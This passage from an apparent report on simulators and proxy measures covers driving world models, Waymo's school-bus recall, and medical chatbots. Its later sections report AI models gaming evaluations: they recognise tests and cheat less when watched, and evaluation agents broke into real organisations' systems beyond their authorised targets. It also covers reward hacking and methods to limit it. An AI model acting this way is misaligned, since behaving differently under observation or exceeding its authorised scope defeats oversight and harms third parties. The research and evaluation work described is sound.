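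But the answer depends on what the other driver would have done, which the recording can't show, so the model has to generate a reaction. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that, for learned simulators in general, matching recorded observations does not establish that the simulator is right once the car leaves the recorded path. They suggest checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Waymo describes its scenes as hyper-realistic, but the announcement contains no figures comparing them with real ones.

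Realistic images can still get the physics wrong because many quantities that determine what happens aren't visible. On a snowy bridge, a car braking from 50 km/h needs about 33 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.3 and about 49 metres if it is 0.2. The snow could look identical in both cases, and a video of either stop would be believable. Training a model to produce believable video therefore does little to favour the correct stopping distance, unless the training data connect that particular snow with its grip.

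Developers can avoid this error by calculating the car's motion with a conventional physics model and using the world model only for the sensor data. The simulation could still get other invisible quantities wrong, such as the depth of floodwater, as well as the sensor readings themselves. Calm water can reflect laser pulses away from the lidar, so a flooded street may return far fewer points than a dry one. A model trained on floods mainly through ordinary video could generate convincing images of a flood but incorrect lidar data.

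How much this matters depends on how the generated scenes are used. If the driving software fails to detect a generated elephant, engineers have found something worth investigating at little expense, even if real elephants move differently. If the software handles the elephant well, they have learned less, because the model may have made the animal too easy to see or too predictable. Training on the scenes is riskier still, since the software can adapt to whatever the model gets wrong. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of learned stand-ins for real environments, warns that confidently wrong ones can be worse than none.

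### Robotaxis and school buses

Some failures on real roads have involved ordinary situations. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It began causing this behaviour after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car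 moved off to clear the path.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In a statement carried by Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its chief safety officer defended the company's overall record with pedestrians but accepted that the cars should behave better around school buses.

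By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the passes had continued after the recall fix. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked the company not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school.

At least one of the later cases happened differently, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles,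 driven by people, also passed the bus while it was stopped.

Neither Waymo's filing nor the NTSB account mentions whether the company had simulated these situations, so neither is evidence that its simulator missed them. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the fix before installing it, but did not describe how. To reproduce the first fault, a simulation would need a school bus, a car that had stopped for it, and traffic that could cause the new prediction software to classify the car as blocking someone. To reproduce the second, it would need a remote assistant who sometimes gives the wrong answer. The assistant is a contextual factor outside the six parts of a driving test, and a simulator could reproduce the street perfectly while modeling the assistant as always correct.

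### Invented cancer patients

Synthetic data can leave out people's circumstances in medicine too. IBM developed Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described internal IBM documents in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*. According to the documents, the developers had trained the program on a small number of synthetic cases instead of real patients' records. The recommended treatments reflected the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

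Invented cases don't expose anyone's medical history, and specialists can enter the treatment they would choose today, while old records show what a hospital did years ago. But an invented patient never recovers or dies, so the only available right answer is the specialist's choice. With so few specialists, the program may learn habits that other experts would dispute. An invented patient also has only the complications that somebody thought to write down.

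The documents contained several recommendations that IBM's medical specialists or customers had judged unsafe or incorrect. In one, the program suggested chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, even though the drug carried a warning about severe or fatal bleeding.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this example came from a test of the system and did not concern a real patient, and stressed that the treating doctor makes the final decision. IBM said that it had improved the program in response to customers' feedback and new evidence, and had issued 11 software releases in the past year. If the hospital was right about the bleeding patient, testing caught the error, but the training cases may still have been inadequate, because testers can catch only the errors that their own cases expose. The published examples also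 don't show how often the program made such errors, or to what extent they came from the synthetic cases rather than from the treatments that the few specialists chose.

### Simulated users

Developers can use another language model to simulate the users of a medical chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK, gave them medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

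Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations suggest why. People often left out important details because they didn't know which symptoms mattered, and the models sometimes misunderstood them. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, it usually suggested others too, and the user didn't always pick the right one. A test that gives the model a complete description removes all of these difficulties.

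Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in about 60.7% of cases. That is closer than 94.9% to the human result, so the simulated users captured some of the difficulty of a conversation but missed much of it. They also varied less than people did, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones, so a developer could not have relied on them to predict which chatbot would help people most. One likely reason is that a language model tends to describe symptoms in full and understand the reply, both of which people found hard.

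The trial was itself a substitute for real use. Participants acted out someone else's illness, and a person in pain may describe their symptoms better or worse than a healthy volunteer reading from a page. The three models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A higher score for a newer model working alone would not show this, since the trial's models already named a relevant condition almost every time when working alone.

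## What do mock tests of general-purpose AI models predict?

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, want to know before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it could deceive the people it works for. Nobody is allowed to test the first two for real, and by the time deception appears in real use, it has already done harm. Evaluators therefore use mock tests. They give the model exam questions on hazardous biology, ask it to attack a simulated network, or have it work in an invented company where it could misbehave, for example by hiding from its user that it couldn't finish a task.

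These tests can mislead for different reasons. High scores on a biology test indicate danger only if they track what a person can do in a laboratory with the model's help. A simulated network can leave out things that stop real attackers, such as staff who notice an intruder. The test set in an invented company relies mostly on the same-behaviour assumption, that the model acts there as it would in a real company.

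### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, the leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning experiments and working out why an experiment had failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such models helped beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

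The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received training in safety and in using language models, but no help with the experiments. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

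In the group with the models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The models had beaten experts on written tests but made no visible difference to the trial's most important outcome.

But nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they found, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

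Single tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with the AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the AI models help at all at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. However, the group with the AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which is consistent with the estimate.

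Hong and colleagues suggest why the models helped less than expected from their exam marks. Experts write the questions in technical language, so a high mark shows how much a model might help an expert. A beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, problems also seen with medical chatbots. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong reagents. Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

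The trial is also a substitute for the real task, and in some respects an easier one. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain, and it didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### What later models might change

Even a precise result from the summer of 2025 would be weak evidence about models released since. Better models may stop giving incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues point to a specialised biology system that already makes fewer of these mistakes. People are also getting more practice at using these models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. But a better model doesn't improve anyone's manual skill, so exam scores may keep rising faster than success in the laboratory.

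Nobody appears to have published a later laboratory trial with novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks, including some of the same exams that evaluators give models. These tasks can show whether a model helps beginners answer more questions correctly, but not whether beginners can do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

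Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in an exercise with specialists in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, its report on tests of the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the exercise's 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

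Participants' opinions are a doubtful measure of how much a model helps. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, participants with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### Recognising a test

Tests of misconduct face a further difficulty, which is that the model may notice the test. A short calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $m_{\text{test}}$ in situations it takes for tests and at a rate $m_{\text{real}}$ in situations it takes for real. It takes a share $q_{\text{test}}$ of the mock situations for tests, and a share $q_{\text{use}}$ of the real ones. If the situations are otherwise alike, then

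$$\text{rate in tests} - \text{rate in use} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})\,(m_{\text{test}} - m_{\text{real}}).$$

The first bracket is how much more often the model suspects a test when it is being tested than when it isn't. The second is how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. If either is zero, the test gives the right rate.

The first bracket can be close to its maximum for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for three signs of recognition in conventional tests and in real ChatGPT conversations.

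| Sign of recognition | In conventional tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning states that it is in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how somebody will grade or oversee it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

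If a model misbehaved in 1% of the situations it classified as real and in none it classified as tests, then at the recognition rates in the first row it would misbehave in at most 0.011% of tests and about 0.95% of real conversations. The rate in real conversations would be more than 80 times the rate in tests.

The rows differ so much because some measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, while others measure whether it thinks about this unprompted. Asking directly gives something like an upper limit on how often a model recognises tests unprompted, and reading its reasoning gives something like a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The telltale signs were often crude, such as exam-style questions.

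In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 records. The models' AUC, the measure also used for the sepsis alerts, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models. Small differences between models mean little, though, because a poorly chosen question lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. The choice of real conversations also matters, since some models' conversations look more like tests than others'.

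Training can unintentionally make models more likely to recognise tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs included a suspicion of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described a similar increase in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities.

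The 2026 system cards mostly show the trend continuing. In 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, Apollo Research found signs that the model recognized it was being tested, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI's card for the next version reports more such signs than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of US models within months. Percentages from different developers are not comparable, because they come from different tests and count different things.

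### Does recognition change behaviour?

The argument for discarding the results is that nobody can tell whether a model behaves well in general or only because it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model stated so often that it was in a test.

The answer depends on the second bracket, which developers measure less often. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes close to measuring it. An automated investigator examined the model's internal workings, and a second model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a definite choice in 43% of the audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) objects that the card doesn't show whether those choices made the model look safer or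 less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the results and can only trust them less.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how telling models they are being tested changes their behaviour. Models received a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, recognising a cheating test would barely change Fable 5.1's results but would make Fable 5.2 look far more honest than it is.

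OpenAI found the opposite error. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar moments of real use. The test checked whether a coding agent, a model that carries out programming work on its own, respects a warning it comes across. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models stated they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of cases in real use.

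The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Developers train agents to ignore malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, so an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one has a reason to ignore it. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting planted instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

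So $m_{\text{test}}$ varies with what the model infers the examiner wants. A developer can't assume that recognizing a test always makes a model look better, and so can't correct for recognition just by subtracting from the score. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

A score can still be useful when a model recognizes the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help a developer choose between two models even if it gives the wrong rate for both, much like the replay scores for driving planners.

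### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can also try to make the first bracket smaller by building tests from real use, so that the tests resemble it. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misconduct. All three signs of recognition appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

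Because the conversations are a fair sample of real ones, the counts also serve as forecasts of how common each kind of misconduct will be after release. Williams and colleagues checked these forecasts across several OpenAI releases. When a kind of misconduct became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, while the prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

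The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, partly because the rates had changed little. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between their set-up and the live service, which better engineering might remove.

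Enlarging a sample of ordinary conversations is a slow way to find very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. Tests built from real use are therefore good for estimating how often everyday misconduct will occur, but poor for finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

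In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised real tasks that its staff had given to a coding agent and ran them in its test environment. Because the tasks were genuine, a model that recognises one as a test must have noticed something artificial in the environment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being in a test during safety tests and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in tests where a simulated user tries to talk the model out of its rules. A higher rate in those tests may be a good sign, because the model sometimes remarks on the attempt.

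Agents are the hardest case because they edit files and send requests to other computers, so evaluators have to supply the replies. Connecting an untested agent to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, but invented replies may contain inconsistencies that reveal the test. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the replies, then showed a judging model one real and one simulated record and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past replies and read-only versions of some services. But OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

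### Evaluations that reached real systems

Faced with this dilemma, evaluators of hacking ability usually choose simulation and rely on it being closed. That assumption failed in July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which makes the attack a case of a proxy objective drawing a system towards the score and away from the task.

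Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

A mistake about whether a test is closed is worse than most errors in a substitute, because the test itself then does the harm. The risk may be greater when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Such behavior only spoils the measurement in a closed test, but it has real consequences if the model can affect systems outside the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's response, which includes stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run.

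OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. The company had already reported that improving a model on tests derived from real incidents made it safer in use, though it gave no figures. The new test, described in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, measures whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The improvement was smaller in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. OpenAI cautions in the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere, partly because of evaluation awareness.

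The two models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's simulated networks. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, without OpenAI's filters for hacking, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Completing an attack depends on skill as well as the tendency to attempt one, so part of the difference may come from Astra being better at hacking. A company deciding whether to give Astra access to its network would still want to know which of the two tests its own network resembles.

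## How can a system be trained safely on an imperfect substitute?

Developers who know that a simulator or proxy is imperfect can correct it, or train the system so that the errors do less damage. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) divide methods for simulators into the same two groups and point out that a perfect simulator is neither possible nor necessary. They aim to minimise the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. Minimising this difference is not enough on its own, because it is also zero for a policy that fails equally in both.

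### Fitting the simulator to measurements

If a simulator's equations are right but its parameter values are wrong, developers can adjust the values until the simulator reproduces measurements from the real machine. Engineers call this *system identification*, or calibration. Suppose a test car takes 14 metres to brake to a stop from 50 km/h. The braking-distance formula gives a friction coefficient of about 0.70, so the team enters that value in the simulator.

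A simulator can match a single measurement with the wrong parameter values. If the real brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the car travels 1.4 of those 14 metres before it starts to slow, and the friction coefficient is 0.78. A simulator with no delay and a lower friction coefficient also stops the car in 14 metres from 50 km/h. From 100 km/h, it predicts 56 metres, while a simulator with the delay predicts 53. The team has to test at both speeds to tell which is right. Robotics teams therefore fit delays and control rates as well as masses and friction, and many repeat the process with data from each new round of real trials.

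Calibration can't repair wrong equations, such as those that treat a flexible robot arm as rigid. To reduce the resulting errors, developers can train a neural network, called a *residual model*, on the differences between the simulator's predictions and real measurements, then add its output to the simulator's. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a network that supplies the forces an aerodynamic model misses when a drone flies fast. But the network learns its corrections from recorded movements, and these corrections may be wrong if training leads the policy to move in other ways. Real machines also change as tyres wear and batteries age, so even a model that fits well at first becomes less accurate.

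### Rebuilding recorded scenes

Developers can build a simulated scene from recordings of a real one, so that it includes some details a designer might leave out, such as a street's faded markings and parked vans. They reconstruct the shapes from images taken at several angles, work out which objects can move and how, and train a model to draw the scene from new viewpoints.

Some of these steps are more reliable than others. Aljalbout and colleagues report that the methods for drawing new views work particularly well, while estimates of object motion from video still differ considerably from reality. The geometry can also be wrong, which may be why some replayed human drives in the study of road turns appeared to leave the road.

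Most recorded drives are also uneventful. To train a braking system, developers have to add a pedestrian who steps out or a car that cuts in, and invent how the pedestrian or driver behaves. Rebuilding a recorded drive makes the setting more faithful, but the dangerous part is still synthetic.

### Varying what is uncertain

When developers can't measure a property accurately, they can train the policy on many values of it. In *domain randomisation*, they choose a range for each uncertain property, such as friction, mass, lighting, sensor noise or delay, and draw new values for each simulated run. They train one policy to do well across all the runs, so it can't depend on a single value, such as a friction coefficient of 0.70.

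Developers have used the method for robot hands that manipulate objects, walking robots and a drone that raced at the level of human champions. Aljalbout and colleagues also credit careful calibration in some of these projects, so the successes don't show how much randomisation contributed. In the ball-balancing experiment described earlier, which is a more direct comparison, the policies trained across varied simulators did far better.

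The benefit is limited to the range the developers choose. Suppose a braking policy can't sense friction and trains only at 50 km/h, on roads with friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.9. On the most slippery of these roads, the car needs 19.7 metres to stop, so a policy that starts braking 20 metres from an obstacle never crashes in training. On an icy road with a coefficient of 0.2, the car would need 49 metres, and the same policy would hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. Training didn't push the policy to brake earlier because 20 metres was enough on every training road.

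Extending the range down to 0.2 would prevent this crash, but the car would then have to start braking 50 metres away on every road, including dry ones where 14 metres is enough. Such early braking would alarm other drivers. A policy that adapts to current conditions can avoid this problem. In *rapid motor adaptation*, a second network estimates those conditions from how the machine has just responded to its commands, and the policy adjusts to that estimate. A car could then brake early only after detecting that its wheels slip. But the estimating network also learns in simulation, so it too may fail in conditions outside the training range.

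One way to set the range of simulated conditions is to widen it automatically whenever the policy succeeds. The resulting policy can handle a lot of variation, but the range grows according to what the policy can learn, not what roads are like. Another way is to estimate the range from real recordings, which keeps it realistic but may miss conditions that nobody has recorded. Neither method can vary something the simulator doesn't contain. For example, if the simulated car has no remote assistant, no choice of ranges will prepare the policy for an assistant who gives the wrong answer.

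### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Randomising the simulator does not correct a flawed proxy objective, because every simulated world rewards the same mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues address this problem by keeping the new policy close to the base policy, since the proxy is known to correlate with the true objective only for the base policy's behaviour.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the new policy's occupancy measure differs from the base policy's. It is the average, over everything the new policy does, of how many times as often the new policy does it as the base policy, minus 1. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the new policy's choices are on average three times as common as they were under the base policy.

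Let $G$ be the new policy's improvement over the base policy on the proxy, and $G_{\text{true}}$ its improvement in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The developer can measure the gain in the proxy, $G$, but not the gain in the true reward, $G_{\text{true}}$. The square-root term in the bound is a penalty for departing from the base policy, and it grows with $\chi^2$. Suppose the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

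The bound gives no protection if the policy does something the base policy never does, because $\chi^2$ is then infinite. It also does not guarantee that training will help, since a policy that copies the base policy exactly satisfies the bound without any improvement.

To use the result, they train the policy to maximise the following quantity, written in the symbols that defined a correlated proxy:

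$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The better the proxy correlates with the true reward, the weaker the penalty. In a complicated task $\chi^2$ cannot be calculated directly, so a second network is trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its output gives the ratios needed to estimate $\chi^2$.

Developers of chatbots already penalise departures from a base model, but they usually compare only the probabilities of each action in the situations the new policy reaches. This can miss gradual drift. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely changes its actions but can still end up with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty is also based on the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and base policies' probabilities, while $\chi^2$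 uses the ratio itself. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is about 7.

The table compares the usual penalty with the $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions. As before, it gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Usual penalty | $\chi^2$ penalty | Training on the true reward |
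|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that followed training on the proxy alone, although the usual one left insulin dosing slightly worse than the base policy. The $\chi^2$ penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic task, possibly because a much better pandemic policy would have to behave very differently from the base policy, which the penalty discourages. The gain for chatbots was small. A chatbot in this task gives a single answer, which doesn't affect any later situation,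 so comparing situations as well as actions makes no difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that comparison to matter for agents that act over many steps.

These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use each method's best penalty strength as judged by the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure.

### Training against many possible objectives

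Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do better under whichever of these rewards is least favourable to it.

The worst case has a formula, so they don't have to search through the possible rewards. With $G$ still the improvement in the proxy, the smallest possible value of $G_{\text{true}}$ is

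$$rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

This resembles the earlier bound, but subtracting $G^2$ avoids penalising a policy for the minimum change needed to raise the proxy. When $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, $\chi^2$ must be at least 1. At that minimum, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 0.8, while the earlier one guarantees only 0.5. When $\chi^2$ is 4, the two guarantees are almost identical.

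Some of the rewards in such a large set are implausible, and preparing for them makes a policy too cautious. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration, and looks for the weights under which the policy performs worst. Developers can inspect these weights to see where the policy is most vulnerable. This version loses some of its advantage if the true reward depends on an unlisted feature, which is the kind of omission that makes proxies fail.

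Liu and colleagues reran the five tasks, so their base figures differ from those above. The last column shows results for the general version of their method.

| Task | Base policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
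| Chatbot answers | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

In traffic, tomato watering and chatbot answers, the cautious method achieved between a quarter and a third less improvement than the simpler penalty. In the other two tasks, it did no worse. The simpler penalty ended below the base policy in the pandemic task, although Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement there, so its benefit in that task may not be reliable.

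In return, the worst case was usually much better. With both methods set for the same correlation, the worst case in traffic was about −51,000 standard deviations for the simpler penalty and −268 for worst-case training. In insulin dosing, the figures were −255 and −1.7, respectively. Part of the difference came from the network that estimates the ratios. Liu and colleagues found that the simpler penalty had originally been used with too little training of this network, which let the policy reach situations the base policy never did. When those situations were excluded, the simpler penalty with a better-trained network had a better worst case in the tomato task than worst-case training.

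Even a worst case of −1.7 doesn't guarantee safety, because the base policy's worst case is zero by definition. In all four tasks with published worst-case figures, apart from the chatbot, the trained policy could still have been worse than the base policy under some reward in the set. The method limits how bad reward hacking can get in these tasks, but doesn't rule it out.

The results also depend heavily on the value of $r$ that the developers assume. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of those four tasks, and in 23 of the 36 cases the trained policy did worse on the true reward than the base policy. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave an improvement. At 0.1, the policy did worse than the base policy in every task, even though very low values should be safe because they should keep the policy close to the base policy. This suggests that training did not find the cautious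 policy that the formula favours. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst case, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and the resulting policy beat the base policy in all four tasks.

A developer can also estimate $r$ by measuring the true outcome for a sample of the base policy's behaviour and using the lower end of the confidence interval. For a car, the base policy might be ordinary human driving, so the developer can collect the sample without trying out a new policy. But if the outcome is a fatal crash, the sample will contain almost no examples of it.

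### Judging imagined behaviour

Both penalties need a proxy to start from. If nobody can write a sensible one, developers can train a reward model on people's judgements, as they do for chatbots. But people can't teach a car to avoid crashes this way unless they see some crashes or near misses, and developers are trying to avoid causing those on real roads.

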